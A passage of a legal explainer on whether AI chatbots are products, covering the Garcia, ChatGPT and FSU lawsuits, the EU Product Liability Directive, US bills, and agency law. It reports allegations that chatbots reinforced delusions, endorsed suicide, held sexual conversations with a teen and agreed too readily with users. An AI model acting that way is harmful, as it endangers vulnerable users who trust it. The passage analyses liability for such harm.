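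Florida's courts follow a summary of tort law that lists examples of products, such as chairs and water heaters, without defining the word. Conway noted that courts generally do not count words and ideas as products. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product in a case where it allegedly distracted a driver who then injured someone else on the road, because the alleged fault lay in the app and not in any idea it expressed. Conway used the same distinction to divide Garcia's complaint.

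| What Garcia complained about | How it fits Conway's line |
|---|---|
| The app did not confirm users' ages | Design |
| It had no way to report problems | Design |
| Users could not exclude indecent content | Design |
| The company programmed characters with human mannerisms | Design |
| Characters had sexual conversations with Setzer | Content |
| Characters made remarks about suicide | Content |

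Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". This is narrower than a ruling that chatbots are products. But Conway also reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, so a plaintiff can seek compensation for harm caused by a conversation if the complaint alleges that a feature of the app made the conversation possible.

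Human mannerisms are the hardest feature to classify as design or expression. An age check works the same way whatever a character writes, but the mannerisms in the complaint included filler such as "Uhm" and characters' insistence that they were real people, which consist of words. A company could argue that these are expression, like a stammer a novelist gives a character. If courts accept that argument, only features like age checks and reporting buttons would still count as design.

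The defendants also argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, much as a beer seller had once been allowed to challenge a law on behalf of young men barred from buying its beer. The company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. It compared the chatbots to video game characters and people on social media, but Conway thought it had not explained how chatbots were similarly expressive. Her order quotes Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked in 2024 whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful.

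Conway concluded that the court was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage", which left the defence available later in the case. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the American free-speech group FIRE, calls the analysis cursory. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out how heavily the judge relied on "at this stage". The order leaves unclear why, if the right belongs to the listener, it should depend on whether a human chose the words.

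Google's position matters to any company that supplies models to others. Conway found that Garcia had alleged enough to sue Google as a component maker. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker was substantially involved in building it into a product that became defective as a result. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the chatbot and supplied computing services it needed to work. Conway added that Google would not be a component maker merely because Character Technologies had used similar technology that Google had made public, which offers some reassurance to developers who publish research or methods.

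In July 2025 the court refused to let the defendants appeal immediately. Rinkerman reports that the parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026 and disclosed little about its terms. No jury heard the evidence and no appeals court reviewed the reasoning, so other judges need not follow the order.

### The ChatGPT cases

Matthew Raine and other plaintiffs have made similar claims against OpenAI. Raine's 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide, and the family alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods with him. They sued in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. On the same day, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including content blocking and access to emergency services (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*).

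The Raines argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, doubts that courts will extend strict liability that far, because they have typically viewed software as a service.

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped the Raine case and 11 others from four California counties into the San Francisco County Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported the grouping, while the Raines and one other plaintiff opposed it. Several plaintiffs seek compensation for their own psychological harm. According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thinking and gave information about self-harm.

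The lawyers who asked for the grouping described ChatGPT almost entirely by its features. They objected to its memory for intimate details, human-like mannerisms, tendency to agree with users, prompts that keep a conversation going, and constant availability. Because these complaints concern how OpenAI built the system, they fall on the safer side of the line Conway drew.

The proceeding has "product liability" in its title, but Murphy did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. The order paused the cases until a trial judge took them over and stopped further challenges to the complaints in the meantime. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that in the Raine case the court has not decided whether OpenAI owed a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused the death. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the groups behind the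 earlier suits, announced three more.

One of the 12 cases has a counterpart in federal court. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after months of conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that his family was spying on him. Adams's estate sued in state court and Soelberg's in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to halt or dismiss the Soelberg case, arguing that it duplicated the state case.

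Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, the judge doubted that a ruling on one death would settle the other. A chatbot that encourages violence towards others does not necessarily encourage self-harm, and OpenAI may have known about one risk but not the other. Hagens Berman, the law firm representing Soelberg's estate, quotes Seeborg as saying that federal courts "frequently" decide product liability questions about new technology.

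The ruling was procedural and did not classify ChatGPT. But Seeborg treated each danger separately, which is a useful guide to what product claims require. A company that has thoroughly tested how its chatbot responds to suicidal users could still face a claim that it neglected users whose delusions turn them against someone else.

### The Florida State University shooting

In April 2025 a gunman opened fire at Florida State University. In May 2026 Vandana Joshi, who represents the estate of Tiru Chabba, one of those killed, sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court. Joshi alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman's delusions, supplied information for the attack, and had no adequate way to pass alarming conversations to a human. She argues that ChatGPT is a product, relying partly on OpenAI's own use of the word. Elizabeth Mall filed a second suit in July. Her *Complaint and Demand for Jury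 Trial* (2026) also names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

In one of the suits, OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the claims. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

"Duty to warn" can mean a manufacturer's duty to warn people about the dangers of its product, or a separate and much rarer duty to alert the police or a potential victim about a dangerous person. American courts usually impose the second duty only where there is a special relationship. The best-known example is a therapist whose patient threatens somebody. OpenAI's defence is strongest against claims based on the second duty, since ChatGPT's users are not its patients.

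The defence is weaker against the claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT badly. In Florida, manufacturers can be strictly liable to bystanders whom they could expect a defective product to injure, so Chabba's estate would not need any relationship with OpenAI. The estate would have to show that people planning violence were a foreseeable group of users and that a better design would have made a difference, but not that OpenAI could have predicted this gunman's plan. Even the negligence claim may survive, because Conway held in *Garcia* that releasing a chatbot can create a foreseeable risk that its maker has a duty to reduce. That order doesn't bind the judges in the Florida State cases, although they also apply Florida law.

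The estate could still lose on causation, because the gunman himself decided to shoot and OpenAI can argue that the same information was available from a search engine. The design Joshi wants would also require OpenAI to choose a threshold at which staff read private conversations. Setting it low would expose many harmless users to scrutiny, but setting it high could mean missing the next attack.

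### K.G.M. v. Meta

Social media companies have faced the same argument for longer, and one case against them has reached a verdict. In March 2026, a California jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. The jury did not consider the product liability claims because the court had already dismissed them, ruling that social media platforms are not products.

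According to SCOCAblog, the court reasoned that a platform is intangible and that everyone uses it differently, so there is no ordinary consumer whose expectations could serve as a standard. The court wrote that applying product law would be like fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole". It regarded product law as the work of another era and thought negligence flexible enough for new technology.

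Other judges have disagreed. In a case about teenagers who bought fentanyl through Snapchat and died, a California court called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the product claims continue. The federal court that handles many of the social media cases examined individual features instead of classifying whole platforms, and asked whether each feature resembled a physical product in how companies distribute it and people use it. Courts have also split over whether Uber's app is a product.

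SCOCAblog argues that the judge in *K.G.M.* confused a product with its output. A hammer is a product whether its owner uses it to build a house or hang a picture. Similarly, a recommendation algorithm is the same for everyone even if no two people see the same posts. Services usually involve a person who adapts the work to a customer, and software removes that person.

The argument fits chatbots better than social media in some respects, because OpenAI's own system writes ChatGPT's answers, while other users write most of what appears on Instagram. It fits them less well in another. A feed can be addictive whatever it contains, so a court can examine autoplay without reading any posts. A court would find it much harder to examine a chatbot's tendency to agree too readily with users without discussing what it wrote to them.

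The verdict shows that plaintiffs can win even if the technology isn't classified as a product. But negligence depends on what a company knew and did, and years of investigations, leaks and whistleblowers had revealed much about the social media companies. Someone hurt by a chatbot released a few months ago may have no comparable evidence. A rule requiring the company to justify its design could decide that person's case. Until appeals courts or a statute settle whether chatbots are products, courts may reach different results on the same complaint.

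### The medicine error as a design defect

The health assistant's wrong advice about medicines closely resembles the mushroom guide's mistake, because in each case people trusted a statement about what was safe and were seriously injured. The 10 patients could bring a strict liability claim if a court saw the assistant as a technical tool that people consult for a particular result, like a chart, but not if it saw the assistant as a guidebook.

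People have begun to bring such claims. Parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs.

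After *Garcia*, the patients' lawyers would probably argue that the assistant lacked a feature, rather than that its sentences were defective. Suppose a system that checked every answer about stopping a medicine against the user's prescriptions and a drug database would cost $1.5 million. Under the risk–utility test, a court would compare that cost with the $4 million of harm expected without the system. If the system prevented all 10 injuries, it would save $2.5 million more than it cost, and a jury could find the design defective without it. The arithmetic is the same as in a negligence case, but the patients would not have to show that a careful company would have discovered the problem before release, and in California the company would have to justify leaving the system out.

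The result is sensitive to facts that the patients can't easily check.

| Assumption | Harm prevented | Total cost of the system | Does the design fail the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It prevents all 10 injuries | $4 million | $1.5 million | Yes |
| It prevents only 3 of them | $1.2 million | $1.5 million | No |
| It prevents all 10, but blocks useful answers worth $3 million to other users | $4 million | $4.5 million | No |

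With these figures, the system must prevent at least four injuries to be worth its price. Only the company knows how often its assistant makes the error and how well a fix works, so it would have a strong position if courts left the burden of proof on the patients.

A company could avoid the calculation by arguing that ordinary users expect chatbots to make mistakes. This argument has some force under the consumer-expectations test, and it gets stronger as people get used to unreliable answers. But advertising a service as a health assistant raises its users' expectations.

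### When the safer version is less useful

The third row of the table raises the most difficult problem. The company could prevent all these injuries at almost no cost by making the assistant refuse all questions about stopping a medicine. Courts can't decide from the risk–utility test alone whether that counts as an alternative design or as a different and worse product.

Courts have had to decide which vehicles to compare when judging a design. In 1974 a federal appeals court declined to compare a Volkswagen microbus with an ordinary car, although the bus's short nose left less metal in front of a passenger in a collision. The short nose gave the bus its space, which was why people bought it. An AI company could similarly argue that people use its assistant because it answers medical questions. The patients would reply that they want the same assistant with a check added, which is more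 like asking for seat belts in the bus.

Most proposed fixes will fall somewhere between the two. An assistant that sends 1 user in 200 to a pharmacist is still a health assistant, but one that sends half its users there may not be. A jury would have to weigh the value of the answers that people lost, including warnings that would have saved some of them from a dangerous drug combination. The 10 patients will appear in court, but the people who lost those answers do not know who they are and will not be there.

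Retraining a language model to stop one error may cause others, so a version that would have protected 10 patients might have harmed 12 different ones. Courts generally ask whether an alternative design would have introduced new dangers, and answering that would require testing both versions on a wide range of questions. The company may also have changed the model several times since the injury. If it did not keep the version that gave the advice, nobody can run the comparison.

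A warning costs less than a redesign, but it protects less. The company could tell users never to stop a medicine without asking a doctor. A patient who sued over a missing warning would have to show that a warning would have made a difference, and under Florida law a person who ignored the label's warning loses. In *Garcia* the judge provisionally accepted the mother's statement that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger. Users who see the same disclaimer under every answer may stop reading it.

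To prepare for claims like these, a company would need to test for each foreseeable danger separately, record which safer designs it considered and why it rejected them, and keep copies of old versions. No court orders this work in advance. The work also creates written evidence of what the company knew. But a company that knows of a danger and doesn't study it risks punitive damages.

The developer of the underlying model could also be liable to the patients, as a component maker. If it sold the company ordinary access to a general model, the patients would have to show that the model itself was defective. If its engineers helped adapt the model for medical advice, the patients could also base their claim on the developer's role in the integration. Developers might therefore give deployers less help, even where it would make the product safer.

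Product law would do little about the assistant's other wrongs. Like negligence law, it generally doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the users who overpaid for a supplement and the one charged $900 for an unwanted order would have to rely on other laws. So would the users whose chats went to an advertiser.

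## From 2024: laws that declare AI a product

American judges have disagreed about whether apps and chatbots are products, and most of their rulings don't bind other courts. A legislature can settle the question with a deeming provision, a clause that says the law treats something as a product. The European Union did this for all software in October 2024, and American lawmakers and campaigners have since drafted similar clauses for AI. All of these texts treat AI as a product, but they differ on what an injured person must prove, who pays, and whether companies have any duties before someone is hurt.

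### What the EU directive covers

Since 1985, an EU directive has required member states to make manufacturers pay for injuries from defective goods, whether or not the manufacturers were careless. It covered movable goods and electricity, so it was unclear whether it applied to software. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces it for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and lists software as a product. The EU also proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in early 2025. According to the law firm Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), the withdrawal leaves the product directive as the EU's main no-fault regime for harm from AI.

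The European Union names AI systems as an example of software and treats their developers as manufacturers in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles. This applies whether the software sits on a phone or runs on the company's servers, so a developer can't avoid being treated as a manufacturer by calling its chatbot a service.

The recitals also state that information is not a product, and give e-books as an example. A mushroom guide therefore stays outside the directive, much as it stayed outside American product law. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied the old directive to an Austrian newspaper whose health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who did so had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A company could argue that a chatbot's wrong answer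 is also information. The best reply is that the recitals describe software as able to cause damage "through its execution", and a chatbot produces its answers when it runs. If those answers didn't count, listing AI systems as products would do little for people injured by chatbots. No court has yet decided the point under the new rules.

Under the directive, an injured person can sue several companies. A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product or puts their own name on it, so a deployer that sells an assistant under its own brand counts, even if another firm built the model. The model's developer is also liable if the model is a defective component, unless it proves that the defect came from the deployer's design or instructions. The injured person can claim the full amount from either company, and the companies then divide the cost. Neither can exclude its liability in its terms of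 service. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, as many AI developers are, its importer or its authorised representative in the EU is also liable.

The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. The maker of an AI agent could be liable under the directive if the agent deleted a family's only copies of its photographs, but not if it deleted a work inbox. The recitals rule out claims based only on financial loss, a breach of privacy or discrimination, although other laws may cover these.

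Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity. The supply is commercial if they charge a price or collect personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. If a company builds exempt software into a product it sells, the company is liable for the defects, not the volunteers who wrote the software. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a model that an AI company publishes free of charge to attract customers to its paid services.

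### Defects that appear after the sale

Manufacturers could traditionally defend themselves by proving that a product was safe when they sold it. This defence suits a ladder that rusts after sale better than a chatbot, which its developer may change many times a year. The new directive removes the defence for defects in software, including updates, that the manufacturer still controls. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can send updates. It is also liable for harm caused by a missing safety update, although the directive does not oblige it to issue any.

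The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive is stricter than American laws about products that learn. Courts must consider how a product's ability to learn after its release affects its safety, and according to the recitals, a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Under California's AB 316, by contrast, a company can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what its system did.

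A European manufacturer has a narrower version of that argument. It must prove that the most advanced knowledge available anywhere would not have revealed the defect at any time while the company controlled the product. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. This defence could work for a new kind of failure, but it is unlikely to work for a chatbot that invents medical facts, because the industry knows that chatbots do this. Member states can abolish the defence, and Finland will continue to exclude it.

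A chatbot released in 2025 falls under the old directive, but a later update that counts as a "substantial modification" makes it a new product, which would bring it under the new rules. Where no product safety law sets the threshold, a change is substantial only if it creates or increases a danger and alters the product in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment. A company that anticipated regular changes of model in that assessment could therefore argue that none of them was substantial.

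### Getting the evidence

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Many claims against AI companies would fail on this requirement if the directive did not also help people obtain evidence.

Once a claimant has shown enough to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. For a chatbot, this might include test results, earlier complaints, system prompts and conversation records. Courts must protect trade secrets and limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate. They can also require the company to present the material in a form an outsider can understand, and the recitals allow for documents the company has to compile for the purpose.

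A court will presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule that exists to prevent this kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, like a glass bottle that explodes.

If a defect is established and the harm is of a kind such a defect typically causes, the court also presumes that the defect caused the harm.

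Another presumption, which matters more for AI, applies when the claimant would face "excessive difficulties" in proving the defect or the causal link because of technical complexity. The claimant then only has to show that the defect or link is likely. According to the recitals, machine learning is one source of such complexity, and the claimant need not explain how the AI system works or why that makes the case hard. The company can try to rebut all these presumptions.

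A weakness of the disclosure rule is that it covers only evidence the company has. A company that never tested its chatbot for a particular danger has no results to hand over, and the directive does not penalise it for failing to create them. The company loses this advantage if another law required it to test or keep logs, because breaking such a safety rule can itself lead the court to presume a defect.

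### Which countries have passed the rules

People generally can't sue a company under a directive until their own country has written it into national law. By August 2026, three of the 27 member states had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026): Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, followed in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, press release, 2026). The German rules cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026).

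At least four countries were therefore ready. In late November, Wolf Theiss still listed Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania as unfinished, although all five had published drafts. In August, Reed Smith had found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing law as closely to the directive as they can. Bulgaria's draft would apply retroactively if its parliament missed the deadline.

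Member states may not make the rules generally stricter or looser, but their versions already differ. Finland and Sweden propose wording that may make it easier for claimants to show excessive difficulties. Each country also decides how to calculate compensation and whether to pay for pain and suffering, so compensation for the same injury could be much higher in one country than in another.

### The medicine error in a European court

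Suppose the health assistant's 10 injured patients live in Germany, and the company launched the assistant there in January 2027. Each patient can sue both the company, which sells the assistant under its own name, and the developer of the underlying model. The patients don't have to show that either company was careless.

A patient would first prove the injury with medical records and the advice with a copy of the conversation. This evidence should make the claim plausible enough for the court to order disclosure. The patient could then ask how often the assistant gave this kind of advice, what tests the company ran, and whether other users had complained.

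The hardest step is proving that the assistant was defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The company would point out that the assistant made this mistake once per 100,000 users, and that careful pharmacists might have made it twice as often. The patients would reply that someone who consults a product sold for health advice can expect it not to contradict a correct prescription. The directive doesn't settle which comparison to use, so Ramakrishnan's baseline problem applies here too.

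The patients could not easily rely on the presumption for obvious malfunctions, because a confidently worded wrong answer looks just like a right one, whereas an exploding bottle is plainly faulty. They would have a better chance with the presumption for complex technology. They would argue that nobody outside the company can trace why the model produced the sentence, and that a system that produces advice to stop taking needed medicines is probably defective. If the assistant also counted as a medical device and failed to meet the safety rules for such devices, the court would presume the defect without that argument.

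Causation should be simpler to prove. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the injury if people who stop this medicine typically suffer that injury. The company could rebut the presumption by showing that the patient stopped taking the medicine before asking the assistant. It could also seek to reduce its liability if the patient was negligent, perhaps by ignoring a doctor's explicit warning. A disclaimer under every answer would not be enough to make a defective assistant safe.

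The cost of a safer design matters less under the directive than in an American court. The directive does not list it among the factors for judging a defect, although courts may consider others. A later, better version of the assistant does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

If one patient wins, that could help the other nine, because the recitals allow a court to find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. "Production series" is a manufacturing term, but it fits software well, since all 10 patients may have used an identical version.

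The directive would not cover the overpriced supplement, the chats that went to an advertiser or the $900 order, because none of them caused injury or damaged property or data.

### The American texts compared

The American texts described here are bills and a model law, not enacted statutes. The AI LEAD Act covers the widest range of subjects. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. Hawley argued that parents can sue when a defective toy car injures a child, and asked why AI should be different, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. The June 2026 copy of PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill as still in committee.

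The bill would create a federal right to sue a developer on four grounds. The first two, defective design and failure to warn, are familiar from the chatbot lawsuits. The third is breach of an express warranty, meaning an explicit promise about the product. A company could be liable on this ground if it advertised its assistant as "checked by pharmacists" when no pharmacist had seen it. The fourth is strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous product. Individuals and state attorneys general could sue, according to *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

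Deployers would be liable mainly if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Even then, a deployer could ask the court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer was available to be sued and able to pay. The EU directive lets the injured person choose between the two companies, but this bill would direct most claims to the developer. The outcome for the health assistant would depend largely on whether the company's system prompt and other adaptations counted as a substantial modification.

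A separate part of the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* covers "unconscionable" limits on liability, meaning terms so one-sided that courts should not enforce them. Its headings also refer to harm "to business or consumer", whereas only individuals can claim under the EU directive. The bill would apply to harm that happened before it became law, which could help people already injured by chatbots. It would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

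The strictest text is *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law that any legislature could adopt, from the advocacy groups Consumer Federation of America, Electronic Privacy Information Center and Fairplay. Section 7 makes a provider liable for any injury that its chatbot causes a user, even if the provider took all reasonable care. It also states that chatbots are products in product liability actions.

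An ordinary product claim requires a defect, but the rule about reasonable care does not mention one. Suppose an AI assistant correctly tells a user that a common painkiller is suitable, and the user has a rare allergic reaction that nobody could have predicted. The assistant had no defect, so an ordinary product claim should fail, but the provider might still have to pay under the literal wording of the reasonable care rule.

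In February 2026, Representative Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz introduced House Bill 5044, the Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026), which uses much the same language. It declares chatbots to be products "for the purpose of strict liability as other product liability actions". The company could argue that this wording includes the usual requirement of a defect, but the patient could point to the next subsection, which requires only an injury.

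Maryland had two bills. House Bill 1250, the Maryland General Assembly's *Consumer Protection and Product Liability* (2026), would be known as the Curbing Harmful AI Technology Act. It would make developers and operators strictly liable for causing a user "injury or harm", and separately allow claims for defects. Product law usually excludes financial losses such as the $900 order, but the word "harm" could cover them. House Bill 952, the Maryland General Assembly's *Consumer Protection* (2026), deals with companion chatbots, but the amended version the House considered in March 2026 contains almost the same product clause. That clause refers to "a chatbot", so a court would have to decide whether it covers a health assistant that nobody uses for company.

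| Text | Who is liable | Must the claimant show a defect? | Who can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive | Developer, deployer that uses its own brand, importer and some others | Yes, with help from presumptions | Any injured individual |
| AI LEAD Act | Mainly the developer | Depends on which of the four grounds applies | Consumers and businesses |
| People-First Chatbot Bill | Anyone who creates, distributes or offers the chatbot | Not under its broadest rule | A "user", defined as any natural person |
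| Illinois HB 5044 | The same | Unclear | The same |
| Maryland HB 1250 | Developer and operator | Unclear | Someone who interacts directly with the chatbot |
| Maryland HB 952 | Developer and operator | Unclear | A "user", which the bill leaves undefined |

The last column would matter to the families of people killed in the Florida State University shooting. The victims had not been using ChatGPT, so Maryland's HB 1250 would not cover them. Illinois and the model bill define a user as any natural person, which could include a bystander, though that is an odd meaning of "user". Under the EU directive, it does not matter who was using the product.

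### Objections to calling AI a product

The most serious legal objection in the United States is that the First Amendment may protect a chatbot's answers as speech. If courts decide that it does, a legislature can't remove that protection by classifying the chatbot as a product. Winters and colleagues write that they drafted their bill to survive constitutional challenges, but a rule that imposes liability for any injury is more vulnerable to a challenge than one limited to defects, because it could penalise a true statement that someone misused. Courts could uphold the clause by applying it only to features such as missing age checks, as in *Garcia*, but that would remove much of what its drafters wanted.

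Another objection is that people who give advice are usually liable only for carelessness. A doctor who gives reasonable advice that turns out badly owes the patient nothing. A developer who had to pay for every bad outcome would face a stricter rule than the doctor even if its software made fewer mistakes, and might respond by making the software refuse medical questions. The main reply is that the developer can spread the cost across users. The medicine errors cost only $4 per user, and a service that people value can probably charge that much more. A free service can't recover the money so easily. The objection is strongest against rules that require no defect. It is weaker against the EU directive, which makes liability depend on whether the product was as safe as people could expect.

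A single $400,000 claim could ruin a small developer. The model bill and the Illinois bill define a provider as anyone who makes a chatbot available, which would include a student who puts a free one on a website. Under the EU directive, a larger company that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree not to pass the cost of a claim back to the small firm, but the injured person can still sue the small firm directly. Supporters of strict rules can fairly answer that an injury is just as serious when a small company causes it, and that companies can buy insurance. But an insurer that can't estimate how often a model will fail may charge more than a small firm can afford.

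Developers of open models can't update or withdraw copies that others have downloaded. The EU exempts those who publish non-commercially. The model bill and the Illinois and Maryland bills have no such exemption, but they regulate chatbots, and the model bill defines the underlying model separately. A developer who published only a model could argue that whoever turned it into a chatbot should be liable instead. That person is best able to test the finished system, but may be anonymous or have no money.

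### Paying for harm and testing for danger

A product clause mainly determines who pays after someone is hurt, and doesn't require a company to test anything before release. Vered Horesh of the company Bria AI, a supporter of the AI LEAD Act, hoped the bill would go "beyond punishment after the fact" by setting clear standards for development. Liability can produce such standards, but only slowly, as courts decide case by case.

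The American texts that require testing do so in separate clauses. The model bill would require providers to assess their chatbots for risks every month and reduce those risks as the state's rules required. Only officials could enforce this requirement, because the bill lets users sue only over its rules on privacy and on what companies tell users. HB 1250 would require monthly safety tests and publication of the results, and would let anyone affected by a violation sue. Both bills would leave regulators to decide what the tests measure. Under monthly testing, unlike approval before sale, a company could release a dangerous chatbot and discover the problem weeks later.

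The model bill's protection for the assistant's other victims also comes from separate clauses. The bill bans the sale of chat logs and sets damages of at least $5,000 per violation. If the company sold the chats of 20,000 users, and each user counted as one violation, it could owe $100 million, or 25 times the cost of the medicine errors. The bill also bars companies from using conversations to choose which ads to show, which could cover the sponsored supplement.

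The EU directive links liability to testing indirectly. A court presumes a defect when a product breaks a relevant safety rule, so ignoring a testing requirement in another law becomes more expensive. Where no law requires testing, the directive leaves the company to decide how much to test.

Britain has started from safety regulation instead. Its Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers make safety rules for products, but defines a product as a tangible item. Ministers could use it to regulate a talking toy, but probably not a chatbot on a website. Members of Parliament have asked for safety tests on chatbots, but these would need a different legal basis or a wider definition of a product. Unlike the American clauses, declaring chatbots to be products under this act would let ministers set requirements before sale, but would not by itself give an injured person a claim.

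Ramakrishnan points out that product law usually depends on a sale, so it can miss harm from systems that a developer uses only internally. The EU directive narrows this gap by treating a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer. It also covers products from their first commercial use in the EU, even if nobody has bought them. An unreleased AI agent working in a developer's Paris office could make the developer liable to an outsider, but only if the agent injured someone or damaged private property or data.

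## From 2024: AI systems and their makers as agents

Product law mostly compensates people for injuries, so it offers little to someone whose AI agent spends money without permission. Agency law addresses that problem for people who act for others, such as estate agents, lawyers and company buyers. It determines when the person they act for must honour the deals they make.

Under current American law, a program can't be a legal agent, but the company behind it can. In 2024, a federal judge let job applicants sue a software company as the "agent" of the employers that used its screening tools. In 2026, an appeals court had to decide whether an AI shopping assistant's visits to Amazon were the acts of the company that built it or of the customers who used it.

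### The rules for human agents

*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang 2026) takes the four elements of an agency relationship from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*. One person, the principal, shows that they want another person to act for them. The other person, the agent, agrees or starts doing the job. The agent acts on the principal's behalf, and the principal has the right to control the agent. A collector who asks a dealer to bid for a painting creates an agency if the dealer agrees, even if they sign nothing. If the four elements are present, the dealer is an agent even if a contract calls them something else.

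The dealer can commit the collector to a purchase only with authority. Actual authority covers what the principal told the agent to do and whatever else the agent can reasonably understand the job to require. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, describe an agent told to send a document to arrive by 10 a.m. for no more than $100. The agent may choose a $95 courier over a $75 postal service that has been unreliable lately. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded that authority and owes the principal the extra $50.

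Apparent authority depends on what the principal has led an outsider to believe. A company that makes someone its vice-president of operations may have to honour a large order from that person, even if it had privately forbidden the purchase. If an agent has neither actual nor apparent authority, the principal generally owes the outsider nothing. The outsider can sue the agent instead, because the law treats agents as guaranteeing that they have the authority they claim. An agent who conceals the principal's existence is personally responsible for the contract. Riedl and Desai explain that without such rules a principal could keep an agent's good bargains and disown the bad ones, and few businesses would want to deal with agents.

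The agent owes the principal four main duties: loyalty, care, disclosure and obedience. Loyalty and care work as they do for a financial adviser, so an agent sent to buy widgets for $10,000 who finds them for $9,000 must pass on the saving. Disclosure means telling the principal whatever they would want to know about the job. Obedience means staying within the authority given and following lawful instructions, but an agent must refuse unlawful ones.

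An agent who defrauds or injures an outsider is personally liable, even while working for someone else. The principal may be liable too, for example if it ordered the wrongful act or if the agent was its employee acting within the scope of the job.

### Testing the program and the company

The definition gives different results for an AI agent and for the company that runs it.

| Element | The program | The company that runs it |
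|---|---|---|
| The principal wants the agent to act | Yes, the user gives it a task | Yes, the user gives the task through the company's service |
| The agent agrees | No, because only a person can take on a legal obligation | Yes, by providing the service |
| The agent acts on the principal's behalf | Usually, unless the company's instructions favour someone else | Often, though the company also pursues its own profit |
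| The principal has the right to control the agent | Partly, since the user can redirect or stop it | Weakly, since the user has no say in how the company designs the system |

The argument for treating the company as the user's agent is weakest on control, because users can't inspect the training or the system prompt. But agency law does not require complete control. Clients can't tell their lawyers how to argue every point, and the *Restatement* accepts that a principal may have no right to control an agent's professional judgement. A lawsuit about hiring raised the question of how much control is enough.

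### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

The main American law against job discrimination, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, applies to employers, and Mobley was not applying to work for Workday. But the act defines an employer to include "any agent" of one, and the federal laws on age and disability discrimination have similar wording. If Workday was the employers' agent, it would be liable for its own part in the rejections, and Mobley would not have to prove a case against each employer.

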